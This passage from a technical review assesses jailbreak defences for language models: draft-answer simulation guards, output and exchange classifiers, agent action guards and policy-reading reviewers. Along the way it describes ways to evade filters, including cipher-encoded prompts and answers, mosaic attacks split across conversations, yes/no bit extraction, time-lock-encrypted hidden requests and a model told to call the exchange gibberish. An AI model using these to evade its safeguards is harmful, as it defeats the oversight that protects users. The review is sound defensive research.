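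All 500 prompts in this comparison were attacks, so a model that called everything harmful would have scored 100%. People also send chatbots harmless stories and half-finished tables, and the experiment does not show how many of these the models would have flagged.

Ding and colleagues also looked for the cause of the gap between recognising and refusing. They found that disguising a request moves its hidden state in the model's final layer towards those of harmless prompts, and that adding an instruction to judge the request moves it back. When judging, the model also gave more weight to the harmful words. In Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5, the share of the original request's words among the 15 most influential tokens rose from 16% to 33%. The shift caused by disguise could weaken MAAG's first stage, which compares hidden states without asking the model to judge the request. A designer could test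 whether the comparison works better with such an instruction added.

SAGE, a defence built on this finding, tells the target model to look for harmful content, break nested tasks into parts and refuse if it finds a problem, all without drafting an answer for inspection. It cut average attack success to 5% on Gemma 2 and to 1% on both Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, far below the rates when the models checked their answers. It also stopped nearly every CodeAttack prompt. The comparison is unequal, though, because SAGE uses detailed instructions written with nested tasks in mind, while the answer check uses one short question.

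### When the answer adds information

These results are compatible. Reviewing the answer adds little when a competent reviewer reads a prompt that states its goal, as with GCG suffixes and much role-play. It adds more when the prompt leaves open what the model will say, as with the essay on criminal justice, or when understanding the prompt takes work that the target model has to do anyway. The answer can also show that a dangerous-looking prompt is harmless.

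*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) tests guards for Anthropic's chatbot Claude on prompts sampled from people who had been trying to break the system. With safety training alone, about 14% of the attacks succeeded. Adding a prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The output filter therefore stopped about three quarters of the attacks that got past the prompt classifier. It may also have been able to catch many of the attacks that the prompt classifier stopped, but the paper does not report results for the output filter alone.

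The successor system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* replaces separate checks of the prompt and answer with an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer as it appears, together with the prompt. Its designers expected this to help with split requests and with coded answers, where a metaphor or substituted word looks innocent without the prompt that set it up. The existing prompt classifier also worked well on the whole exchange, so it needed no special training for this.

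Leng and colleagues' reviewer likewise sees both the prompt and the draft. This design assumes only that a reviewer judges better with both than with the prompt alone. None of these experiments tests that assumption directly on well-disguised attacks, with the same reviewer and instructions and a matching set of harmless prompts.

### Answers in code

An attacker can ask for the answer in a cipher and decode it after it leaves the system. The argument that a harmful answer must state the harm openly, even if the prompt disguises it, then fails. Wang, Bai and colleagues accept that backtranslation may fail here, since the second model may be unable to guess a request from text it can't read.

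Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that the difficulty is fundamental. They assume that a model can apply any reversible transformation *g* that a user describes, that the user may know how to reverse it, and that if a text *x* is forbidden, *g*(*x*) is also forbidden for anybody who can decode it. Under these assumptions, a guard that sees only the answer has to permit everything or nothing.

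The proof starts with a guard that permits some texts, including a soup recipe, and forbids others, including instructions for tax fraud. Some reversible transformation turns the fraud instructions into the recipe. A user who knows that transformation could read the recipe as instructions for fraud, so the guard has to forbid the recipe. The same argument applies to every permitted text.

In practice an attacker can't easily use that transformation. To write a rule that turns one particular set of instructions into one particular recipe, he would already need the instructions. So he has to use a general cipher, and most general ciphers produce text that looks scrambled. In Glukhov and colleagues' illustration, the user sends "all animals are equal" with every letter shifted three places, and the reply is the end of Orwell's sentence, shifted the same way. A guard could refuse answers it can't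 read, which would inconvenience people who work with encoded data but wouldn't block everything.

A reviewer that also sees the prompt can do better still, because the prompt often explains the cipher. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover a reviewer that reads both the prompt and the answer. The exchange classifier likewise uses the prompt to detect coded language in the answer.

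Wang, Hughes and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the prompt is also in code and tells the model to insist afterwards that the exchange is gibberish. A reviewer who doesn't know the code could learn nothing from the prompt, the answer or questioning the model. They could not construct a working example, but they expect the problem to matter more as models become more capable than the people and programs that check them.

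Computer programs are hard to judge for another reason. Glukhov and colleagues cite Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general procedure can determine from a program's text whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being malicious. The theorem assumes a machine with unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real ones, but detecting malware is still hard in practice, particularly when its author is trying to avoid detection.

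### Harmless facts and harmful purposes

Some answers are harmful only because of what the user plans to do. A patient and someone who intends to drug another person's drink may both ask how long a sleeping pill takes to work, and the correct answer is the same for both.

Drafting an answer can't help here. The model doesn't know the user's purpose except through the prompt, so the answer can't contain any information about the purpose that the prompt lacked. In information theory this is the data-processing inequality. If *U* is the user's purpose, *P* the prompt and *A* the answer, then

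I(*U*; *A*) ≤ I(*U*; *P*),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. An answer can make a hidden request easier to recognise, but it can't supply a motive that the user left out.

A reviewer who reads only the answer can, however, miss a harmful intent that the user revealed in the prompt. If the prompt says that the other person mustn't notice the pill, and the answer is "about 30 minutes", the reviewer never sees the most important evidence. This is a strong reason to show the reviewer both the prompt and the answer.

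Backtranslation has the opposite problem. Its instructions ask for the most harmful request that could have produced the answer, so an ordinary fact may lead to an accusation. Wang, Bai and colleagues guard against poor guesses by checking how well the guessed request *S′* predicts the first *N* tokens of the answer *O*:

*l* = (1/*N*) Σ log P(*O*ᵢ | *S′*, earlier tokens of *O*)

If *l* is below −2, the system ignores the guess and releases the answer. A value of −2 means the target model would have given each token an average probability of about 14% (geometric mean). Without this check, the average quality of Vicuna's answers to harmless prompts fell from 6.80 to 6.11 out of 10, largely because the system refused some of the prompts. With the check, it fell to 6.34.

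The check removes guesses that don't fit the answer, but a sinister guess can also fit. "About 30 minutes" is at least as likely an answer to "How long before the pill in her drink works?" as it is to the patient's question.

The bomb-making study avoided the problem by judging answers only on whether they gave the user a dangerous new ability, regardless of the user's purpose. That works for bombs because few people have a good reason to want detailed instructions. Under the same test, a model would have to answer either everyone who asks about the sleeping pill or no one.

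### Harm spread over several answers

An attacker can also divide the work across several conversations. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of a program that secretly records what somebody types. One conversation asks for a function that logs keystrokes, another for a function that emails a file, and a third for a polite company message asking the recipient to download an attachment. Each answer has common legitimate uses, and the attacker combines the three.

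"Mosaic prompts" request the harmless parts of a forbidden text separately. The text can be written as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *e*ₙ), where the *e*ᵢ are the parts and *S* is the structure that joins them. DrAttack also splits a request into parts, but the target model reassembles them in a single answer, where a reviewer can see the result. In a mosaic attack, the assembled text never passes through the system. Reading each prompt together with its answer doesn't help, and neither does a perfect simulator, because every prompt and every draft is harmless on its own.

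In the most extreme version, a guard allows only two answers, such as "yes" and "no". The attacker asks the model to convert a forbidden text into binary and report one digit at a time, with "yes" for 1 and "no" for 0. The attack works only if the model reproduces the same hidden text in each conversation and nothing blocks the instructions before they reach the model. At eight digits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 questions.

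Glukhov and colleagues qualify how much this matters in practice, because the attacker has to know the structure already, and that is sometimes the difficult part. A model that will print any letter of the alphabet doesn't help someone who doesn't know which letters to ask for. The danger is greater when the parts are hard to produce and easy to combine, as they may be for a programmer who understands how ransomware works but doesn't want to write the code.

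To detect such an attack, a guard has to compare requests over time, and a determined attacker can spread the requests over several accounts or several companies' models. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by monitoring users and controlling who can access which capabilities, instead of relying on a better judge of individual answers.

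## How well a simulated answer stands in for the real one

Most experiments on reading answers used the target model's own answers. MAAG instead reads a draft by GPT-4o mini, though it protected five open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters: Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and two sizes of Vicuna. The second premise is that a prompt leads to a harmful draft if and only if it would lead to a harmful answer from the target model.

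A mismatch can let attacks through, but it can also make the guard block a prompt unnecessarily, when the draft is harmful and the real answer would have been harmless. This hardly matters if an attacker wrote the prompt, but an honest user loses an answer.

Leng and colleagues report how often MAAG labelled prompts correctly, but not how often the simulator's draft agreed with the target's answer. Evidence that the draft can stand in for the real answer therefore has to come from elsewhere.

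### Where the two models can differ

| Difference | How it lets an attack through | How it blocks a harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Safety training | The simulator writes something mild where the target obeys | The simulator adds dangerous detail that the target would leave out, or refuses needlessly |
| Decoding and translation | Only the target understands the prompt | The simulator mistranslates an innocent phrase |
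| System prompt and conversation history | Earlier messages contain the harmful part of the request | Missing context would have shown that the request was legitimate |
| Tools | The target retrieves dangerous material that the simulator can't reach | The simulator guesses wrongly what a file contains |
| Chance | The draft happens to be harmless and the real answer doesn't | The draft happens to be harmful and the real answer doesn't |

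In Leng and colleagues' experiments, the simulator was probably better at decoding than the targets. Its draft could expose a Base64 request that a small target would have answered with nonsense. Blocking that prompt counts as a correct detection but prevents no harm. An operator protecting a large commercial model would be tempted to use a smaller simulator to save money, and attacks that the simulator couldn't decode would then get through. The choice of model matters, since MAAG's results on Base64 and Zulu changed when Leng and colleagues switched the simulator and reviewer models.

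Missing context is easier to fix, because the operator can give the simulator the same system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and conversation history as the target. Suppose a user spends several messages agreeing with the chatbot that "bread" will mean an explosive, and then asks how to make the bread. A simulator that receives only the last message drafts a recipe for a loaf, while the target, which has the whole conversation, explains how to make the explosive. A simulator without the system prompt may also refuse questions that the target would answer, such as ordinary questions from users at a security company whose system prompt explains that they analyse malware.

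### What a refusal by the simulator means

When the simulator refuses a prompt, its draft contains nothing harmful. A reviewer that checked the draft only for harmful content would approve the refusal, and the prompt would go on to a target model that might comply. Good safety training would then make the simulator less useful for detecting attacks. If it refused 95 of 100 attacks, the reviewer could catch at most five.

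A designer can avoid this by treating every refusal as an alarm. How much a refusal proves depends on how rarely the simulator refuses harmless prompts. Let π be the share of attacks among the prompts it receives, *a* the share of attacks it refuses and *h* the share of harmless prompts it refuses. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack | refusal) = *a*π ÷ (*a*π + *h*(1 − π)).

Suppose the simulator refuses 60% of attacks and 2% of harmless prompts. If it receives only suspicious prompts, and one in ten is an attack, a prompt it refuses has a 77% chance of being an attack. If it receives all traffic, and one prompt in a thousand is an attack, the chance is 3%.

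Alternatively, the designer can have the guard ignore the simulator's refusals. The guard then needs another way to decide, such as a second draft from a less restrictive simulator or a judgement based on the prompt alone. This protects users from the simulator's over-refusal, but it also discards a warning that may well be right.

When the simulator refuses, MAAG's reviewer judges the refusal against the user's prompt, which amounts to classifying the prompt. This may account for much of MAAG's success. Leng and colleagues used each target model to generate the attacks against it, so a GCG suffix tuned to Vicuna, for example, may have had no effect on a simulator such as GPT-4o mini. The simulator could then have refused the plainly worded request before the suffix, and MAAG would have caught the attack without a harmful draft. The published results don't separate these cases from those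 in which a harmful draft revealed the attack.

A simulated refusal may also add little to the information available before the simulator starts writing. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) tests whether a simple linear formula, applied to the hidden state of the prompt's last token, can predict if a model's most probable answer will be a refusal. When a prompt the model would refuse was paired with one it would answer, the formula scored the first higher in more than 99% of pairs on all seven models. An operator with access to the simulator's hidden states might therefore get most of the warning a refusal provides without generating a draft.

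### Aligned, uncensored or a copy

Let *p* be the probability that the target gives a harmful answer to an attack, and *q* the probability that the simulator does. Assume that these outcomes are independent, that the reviewer never makes a mistake about the draft, and that the guard releases the prompt whenever the draft is harmless, even if it is a refusal. The attack then succeeds with probability

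*p*(1 − *q*).

Suppose an attack works on the target 60% of the time without the guard. An aligned simulator, meaning one with strong safety training, might write a harmful draft only 5% of the time. The attack would then succeed 57% of the time, making the guard almost useless. An uncensored simulator, which never had such training or has had it removed, might write a harmful draft 95% of the time, which would cut the attack's success rate to 3%. A copy of the target would write one 60% of the time, which would cut the success rate to 24%.

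Blocking the prompt when the simulator refuses helps the aligned simulator most. Suppose it refuses 90% of the time, writes something harmful 5% of the time and something harmless the remaining 5%. Only the harmless drafts let the prompt through, so the attack succeeds 3% of the time, the same as with the uncensored simulator. The aligned simulator then does well even though its answers are nothing like the target's.

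An uncensored simulator comes closest to showing what a user is really asking for, but it also creates false positives. If a novelist asked for a scene in which a character poisons her husband, the target model would write the scene and leave out the dose. An uncensored simulator might include the dose, and the reviewer would then flag an ordinary request. With such a simulator, MAAG's memory of simulated answers would also gradually fill with harmful instructions that somebody could steal.

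A copy of the target has the same knowledge and weaknesses, so attacks that work on the target should usually work on the copy. A merely similar model may come close. In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found that a jailbreak's strength against one model and the similarity of that model's internal representations of text to a second model's both help predict whether the jailbreak will work on the second. They also made attacks transfer better by training the first model on the second model's answers to harmless prompts. They did this to build a substitute on which to develop attacks, but a defender might use the same method to build a simulator that costs less to run.

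*Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) examines using transfer for defence, by having small models answer a prompt before the large one does. In one of its examples, an AutoDAN prompt made for Llama 3 70B also drew an unsafe response from OPT-125m, a model less than one five-hundredth the size. This is encouraging, but OPT-125m has no safety training, so it might well have complied with the undisguised request too. A model that small will also fail to understand many prompts that a large one can follow.

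### Chance differences between two answers

Even an exact copy can give a different answer, because a language model normally picks each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed. With *q* equal to *p*, the attack succeeds with probability *p*(1 − *p*). If the guard asks for *k* independent drafts and blocks the prompt when any of them is harmful, this becomes

*p*(1 − *p*)^*k*.

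| Chance of a harmful answer, *p* | Attack succeeds with no guard | With one draft | With three drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% | 7.3% |
| 0.3 | 30% | 21% | 10.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 6.3% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 9% | 0.1% |

Checking one draft limits an attacker to at most a 25% chance of success on a single try. But it does little against unreliable attacks, because a prompt that rarely produces a harmful answer will rarely produce one in the draft. An attack that succeeds 10% of the time without the guard still succeeds 9% of the time with it.

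An attacker who can retry does much better. At *p* = 0.3, ten attempts against a guard that uses one fresh draft each time succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.79¹⁰, or about 91%. Using three drafts per attempt reduces this to 66%. Suspending an account the first time the guard flags one of its prompts helps more. With one draft, each attempt has a 21% chance of succeeding and a 30% chance of being flagged, so the attacker's chance of succeeding before being suspended is 0.21 ÷ (0.21 + 0.30), or 41%. With three drafts, it is about 14%. These figures assume that the attacker has only one account.

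Attacks succeed less often if the guard also treats refusals as alarms. Suppose the copy gives a harmful answer 30% of the time, refuses 60% of the time and writes something harmless but useless the other 10%. The guard now releases the prompt only after a useless draft, so a single attempt succeeds with probability 0.1 × 0.3, or 3%, instead of 21%. However, the guard also blocks more harmless prompts. If it checks three drafts, each with an independent 2% chance of refusing a harmless prompt, and treats any refusal as an alarm, it blocks 5.9% of harmless prompts.

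The calculation probably overstates the problem of chance, because it gives every attack prompt the same *p*. If *p* varies between prompts, with an average of *p̄*, the average success rate against one draft is

*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) − Var(*p*),

where Var(*p*) is the variance of *p*. Suppose 30% of attack prompts always work and the rest never do. The average is still 0.3, but the variance is 0.21, so the success rate against the guard falls from 21% to zero. The draft always shows what the real answer will be.

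Some evidence suggests that models are closer to this second case. If a simple formula can predict a refusal from the prompt's hidden state, the decision to refuse depends heavily on the prompt and less on later chance. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* also tests random sampling at a temperature of 2, an unusually high setting that makes improbable tokens much more likely. It uses prompts for which the model's greedy answer (written by always picking the most probable token) was neither harmful nor a refusal. Only 0.72% to 1.40% of the random answers to those prompts were harmful, depending on the model, though even a chance that small would help an attacker who keeps trying.

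Refusals were less stable. Where the greedy answer was a refusal, 43% of the random answers departed from its wording within four tokens, and about half of those no longer began with a recognised refusal. This could mislead a guard that detects refusals by their first words, even if the rest of the answer is harmless. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) also describes refusals as inconsistent, based on 20 answers from each of four models to each of 876 harmful requests. Those requests were undisguised, so the results don't show how much chance affects jailbreaks.

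An operator can remove most of the randomness by using greedy decoding for both the draft and the real reply. If the simulator is an exact copy of the real model, the draft and the reply should then be nearly identical, apart from small differences caused by hardware rounding. But the operator could then just release the approved draft, which would make the guard an output filter.

### Guards weaker than the model they protect

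If a prompt is beyond the abilities of a simulator that uses little compute, generating more drafts won't make up for that. Ball, Gluch and colleagues proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) that for some models, no filter much faster than the model can reliably identify harmful prompts.

Their main theorem has several assumptions. The filter's designers may query the model while training the filter, but when the filter runs, it has neither full access to the model's weights nor enough computing time to simulate the model. The innocent prompts must be varied enough to hide a message in, and the filter must accept most of them, since one that rejected everything would be safe but useless. Finally, time-lock puzzles must exist. These are problems that take a long time to solve, even on many computers at once, although the person who sets one can find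 the answer quickly.

The puzzle in the proof is to start with a number *r* and square it *t* times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by *n* each time. The attacker makes *n* by multiplying two secret prime numbers. For example, suppose *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to work through all ten squarings, which give 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and finally 16. This is the remainder of 2 to the power 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the attacker can use the primes to shorten that exponent. Since (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, and 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 60, the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With large primes and a large *t*, the attacker does vastly less work than the solver.

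The attacker encrypts a harmful request, using the answer to a puzzle as the key, then hides the puzzle and the encrypted request in an ordinary-looking prompt. To write this prompt, the attacker runs a language model and replaces the random numbers it uses to choose words with the data to be hidden. Ball and colleagues construct a model that recovers the data from the wording, solves the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out. A filter without enough time to solve the puzzle cannot tell this prompt from an innocent one.

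The theorem shows that such a model can exist, but not that any chatbot in use is vulnerable in this way or how often real filters fail. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their model's behaviour is contrived, but they defend the result as a warning because weaknesses in cryptography that once seemed artificial have led to real attacks. In practice, an attacker could get a similar effect with a cipher or language that only the stronger model can interpret.

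The theorem also doesn't cover a simulator as capable as the target. An exact copy of the constructed model would solve the puzzle and draft the harmful answer, which a reviewer could then read. Ball and colleagues separately object that somebody would have to make such a powerful filter safe as well. That objection has less force against a simulator, because its drafts never reach the user, but it still applies to the reviewer.

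Two further theorems cover filters with much more computing time, even more than the model has. They assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, either by sharing a secret key or by publishing a key that the attacker can use to encrypt requests. A more powerful simulator from another company would not have the secret needed to decrypt these requests, but an exact copy of the model would.

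Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for output filters, but only where harm is very hard to recognise. They note that an output filter is easy to build when a reader can easily tell that an answer is harmful. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a plainly written weapon recipe and is more relevant to a complicated plan whose damage appears only when somebody carries it out.

### Predicting what an action will do

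Agents are models that use tools such as a browser or a command line, and the harm their actions would do often can't be judged from the actions alone. The command to delete a folder is the same whether the folder holds temporary files or the only copy of a company's accounts. A simulator for an agent therefore has to predict the effects of an action as well as the action itself.

Researchers first used simulated tools mainly for testing. In 2023 the ToolEmu project had a language model imitate tools' responses, so testers could see an agent's dangerous mistakes without real damage. Newer guards make predictions while the agent is working.

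A guard can also review an action without simulating anything. In *SafeMobile*, Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to inspect each action that a phone-operating agent proposes before the phone carries it out. The reviewer receives the user's task, a description of the screen, the proposed action and the two previous steps. Because it judges the agent's real proposal, there is no simulated draft that could differ from the real action, but the reviewer has to work out the consequences itself. It is instructed to approve an action when unsure, the opposite of MAAG's rule, to avoid interrupting legitimate tasks.

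This guard reduced the attack success rate from 86.1% to 8.4% as judged by GPT-4, and from 72.2% to 16.7% as judged by humans. (Another table in the paper swaps the 8.4% and 16.7%, but the results by category support this order.) The agent completed as many normal tasks with the guard as without it. But the sample was small. Every category's rate is a multiple of one sixth, which suggests six attack tasks in each of the six categories. The guard would then have missed three attacks by GPT-4's count and six by the human count.

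*SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model as a world model for agents that operate a computer, predicting how an action will change the agent's surroundings. In one example, an agent changes the computer's main Python installation. This gets a project running but breaks other programs that depend on the old version.

For each action the agent proposes, SafePred's world model predicts the next state of the screen and the longer-term effect on the task. It then lists the safety rules that the action would break, and a fixed formula turns the list into a risk score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the agent receives an explanation and must revise its action and, if necessary, its plan.

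Using Qwen3-Max as the world model raised the agent's safety rate from 87% to 99% on OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks with safety risks. This rate counts tasks that the agent either completed without breaking a rule or safely left unfinished. The share of tasks it finished rose from 22% to 35%. These results depended on the quality of the predictions. Four of the other models that Chen and colleagues tried reached only 92% to 94% on safety and 19% to 24% on finished tasks. The researchers found that open models without extra training often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous, so a weak predictor blocked harmless actions.

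The evidence that SafePred prevents delayed harm is thin. Chen and colleagues report that it raised safety on tasks with long-term risks from 93.2% to 100%, but the percentages imply a set of 44 tasks, so the gain came from three of them. A general safety instruction without prediction also reached 100%, although the agent then finished only one of the 44 tasks.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of guard more closely. When agents could consult a world model but were free to ignore it, safety sometimes fell. Qwen3.5-27B's score for respecting limits on tools and data in office-style tasks dropped from 76.8 to 73.4 out of 100. When the guard could block actions, the score rose to 85.1. Blocking made all four agents safer on these tasks, but three completed less of their work. Results on simulated household tasks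 were mixed.

Zhao and colleagues also compared the world models' predictions with recorded sequences of actions. Several models missed many more risky actions when predicting beyond the next action, even though their overall accuracy stayed fairly steady. Accuracy can stay high despite these misses because most actions are safe. If one action in twenty is risky, a model that never gives a warning is right 95% of the time. Simulating the intermediate steps did not reliably help. At the longest range, Qwen3.5-27B recognised fewer risky actions when it predicted each step in turn than when it judged the later risk directly.

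They then changed the feedback that the blocking guard gave Qwen3.5-27B. In one version, the guard ran each proposed action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system, and reported what actually happened.

| Feedback to the agent | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| No guard | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal prediction | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Same verdict, unrelated explanation | 88.6 | 71.9 |
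| Verdict and explanation reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Real result from a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

The reversed predictions produced the highest safety score because an agent that gets almost nothing done has few chances to break a rule. A safety score is therefore hard to interpret without the completion score. The unrelated explanations left the guard's verdicts intact, so that row shows only that the agent could be safe without a useful explanation, though its work suffered somewhat.

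The sandbox's result matched the real one for each action it tested, but the agent was no safer than with ordinary predictions. Zhao and colleagues found that the agent still broke rules later in the task, after the sandbox had correctly shown the effects of earlier actions.

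## How well a reviewer applies a written policy

The third premise is that the reviewer applies the policy correctly. Even a perfect simulated answer offers no protection if the reviewer misjudges it. The easiest test is on ordinary cases, where nobody has written the text to deceive the reviewer. Even there, the policy may define harm poorly, or the reviewer may misapply a good definition.

| Source of the error | Harm gets through | A harmless answer is lost |
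|---|---|---|
| Bad definition | The policy forbids help with weapons but forgets poisons | The policy forbids any mention of doses, so a patient can't ask about paracetamol |
| Bad enforcement | The reviewer overlooks a recipe for poison in a long story | The reviewer takes a chess player's plan of attack for a threat |

An operator can fix a bad definition in the policy by rewriting it, but a better reviewer would only enforce the mistake more faithfully. If the reviewer enforces the policy badly, the operator needs a better model or clearer instructions.

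### Forbidding a single word

Kim and colleagues tested enforcement on its own by forbidding the word "purple", a rule whose meaning nobody could dispute. They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to draw out the word and kept 285 for the final test. Three open models avoided the word in only 11% to 15% of their answers. The researchers then trained each model on pairs of answers, one with the word and one without. After training, all three avoided it every time. When asked what red and blue make, one model replied that the result was a colour between the two.

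Enforcement looked perfect on ordinary questions, but the trained models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when the same questions had GCG suffixes attached. A reviewer needs high accuracy on ordinary cases, but that accuracy is weak evidence of how well it will do against an attacker.

A program that searches the finished answer for "purple" can't fail in this way, because the check and the definition are the same. Kim and colleagues applied the idea to DecodingTrust, a benchmark that counts a text as toxic if an automatic scorer called Perspective API rates it above 0.5. Five models produced toxic text in 32% to 92% of cases. When the researchers used Perspective API to filter the outputs, the rate fell to zero, and the models' scores on SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, did not change. The rate was guaranteed to be zero because the same tool filtered and scored the outputs.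 A benchmark of this kind measures how well a definition is enforced, but doesn't test the definition itself.

The definition used by another benchmark, HarmBench, did much worse. HarmBench marks answers with a version of Llama 2 13B trained to copy GPT-4's verdicts. As a filter on SQuAD, this classifier rejected 64.3% of a model's answers to harmless reading questions and cut the model's score from 51.7% to 16.8%. It is hard to say which kind of error this was, because the classifier learned from examples and there is no written rule to compare its verdicts with.

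### From one word to a full policy

When Phute and colleagues asked a model whether a text was "harmful", that one word was the whole policy. The model had to rely on the definition it had learned in training, which an operator can't inspect or change.

A list of categories, such as violence or fraud, is more specific. Guards such as Meta's Llama Guard learn a fixed list in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), a traditional classifier infers what the policy prohibits from thousands of texts that people have labelled under it, without being given the policy itself. Such classifiers are fast and can be very accurate, but they must be retrained when the policy changes.

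The third option is to give the reviewer the whole policy, with definitions and exceptions, each time it judges something. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models, with roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, work this way. Given a policy and a text, they reason about how the policy applies and return a verdict with the reasoning. A forum for video games could supply its own rule on posts about cheating and revise it the same day. OpenAI often launches a new product with strict policies and adjusts them as it learns more about the risks. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) provides ready-written policies for services that teenagers use.

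A policy's exact wording can decide the verdict. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempts an operation and fails. The agent has broken a rule against attempting the operation, but not a rule against completing it. A reviewer given only the word "harmful" couldn't know which rule the operator had in mind.

A long policy can still be bad. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested reviewers with five rules. Under one of them, an answer is harmful if it contains information somebody could misuse, even if the answer was meant as a warning. Read literally, that rule would make a leaflet on which medicines not to take together harmful. MAAG's instructions have the opposite weakness, because they leave much of the definition to the reviewing model.

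### How accurate policy-reading reviewers are

In *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), OpenAI gave its reviewers several policies at once and counted a case as correct only if every verdict matched the reference labels. The 120b model was correct in 46.3% of cases and the 20b model in 43.6%. GPT-5, a much more general model, scored 43.2%, and OpenAI's internal reviewer scored 52.2%.

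These figures understate a reviewer's accuracy on a single policy, because they count an answer as correct only if the reviewer judges every policy correctly. If a reviewer judges *m* policies and gets each right with independent probability *a*, it gets all of them right with probability *a*^*m*. With ten policies, an accuracy of 92.6% on each would produce a score of about 46%. OpenAI doesn't state how many policies it used, so the accuracy on a single policy is unknown. A jailbreak guard also has an easier task, because it only has to detect whether a text breaks any rule, not identify which ones.

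OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of about 83% on one public collection of labelled text and 79% to 80% on another. OpenAI warns that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform it, so a reviewer that reads the policy may not be the best choice for a well-understood risk with many past cases.

A written policy seems to help more with unfamiliar material. *SafePro* (2026) tests guards on unsafe instructions to agents doing professional work. With a policy written for the purpose, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model had a detection accuracy of 50.5%, against 10.9% for Qwen3Guard, which has fixed categories. Even gpt-oss-safeguard missed many of the unsafe instructions. The two guards also differ in size and training, so the policy may not account for the whole gap.

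In *AdaGuard*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared many reviewers on the same tests. Despite its name, their guard is different from Feng and colleagues'. The table gives F1 scores, in per cent, for a selection of the reviewers. The first results column uses policies from categories the researchers kept out of AdaGuard's training. The second uses XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous.

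| Reviewer | Unfamiliar policies | XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (fixed categories) | 73.7 | 88.8 |
| WildGuard 7B (fixed categories) | 77.5 | 93.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low reasoning effort | 86.7 | 89.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high reasoning effort | 77.7 | 83.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B (general model) | 88.8 | 94.5 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning only on hard cases | 88.2 | 90.0 |

The reviewers that read a policy generally did better on unfamiliar policies, but a guard with fixed categories beat most of them on XSTest. Gemma 4, a general model given suitable instructions, did slightly better than AdaGuard on both, although AdaGuard is much smaller. Models wrote most of the reference labels for the unfamiliar policies and people checked their quality, so the scores on those policies partly measure agreement with other models.

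More reasoning made gpt-oss-safeguard worse, and the average time per case rose from 8 seconds to 63. The scores alone don't explain the decline. Longer reasoning may give the model more chances to invent an exception, or some answers may have ended before reaching a verdict. OpenAI cautions that the model's reasoning can include rules that aren't in the policy it was given.

Kazemi Rad and colleagues designed AdaGuard's training with this danger in mind. When the model reasons about a case, it must also give a verdict without reasoning. It earns the highest reward, 1.5, if reasoning corrected a wrong verdict. It loses 1.25 if reasoning made a right verdict wrong, and 0.75 if both verdicts are wrong. The model thus learns to predict which policies are hard to apply to a given text, and to reason only about those.

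A guard that accepts any policy may still apply some kinds much better than others. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on records of agents' behaviour under policies of 1 to 100 rules. Their 4-billion-parameter model was right in 89.3% of cases from the same collection but only 71.8% on DynaBench, another test of user-written rules. DynaGuard-8B did better on DynaBench (80.1%) than on Feng and colleagues' cases (64.1%). An operator with an unusual policy should therefore test a reviewer on that policy before relying on a published score.

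### Agreement with a human judge

Biskupski and Kleber asked how often automated judges agree with a person. They collected 534 items in eight sets, six about undesirable content and two about correctness, and one annotator labelled every item. The researchers began with 37 general models and five styles of instruction, then dropped those that could not return a verdict in a usable format, made too many mistakes or ran too slowly, which left twelve models and three styles.

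The best judge was GPT-4o, which achieved an F1 score of 0.96 with instructions containing the five rules and two worked examples. Models with 32 billion parameters or more generally benefited from such detail, but most smaller ones did better with shorter instructions. A careful policy may therefore help a small, cheap reviewer less than its operator expects. When the researchers repeated every judgement five times with the randomness turned down, each judge's verdicts matched at least 95.5% of the time.

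A reviewer can be consistent and still be wrong, and agreement with one annotator is only limited evidence that it is right. With labels from a single person, we can't tell how often two careful people would disagree, which would indicate how much accuracy to expect. The jailbreak set had only 34 items. The study offers little guidance on borderline requests, where people disagree most about what a policy means.

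One style of instruction resembled simulation, telling the judge to write its own answer to the user's question before comparing it with the answer under review. This gave worse and less consistent results than the rules alone or the rules with examples, so Biskupski and Kleber abandoned it. The result doesn't count heavily against MAAG, because the judge already had a real answer to read and had to do everything in one response, whereas MAAG has no real answer yet and uses a separate simulator to write the draft.

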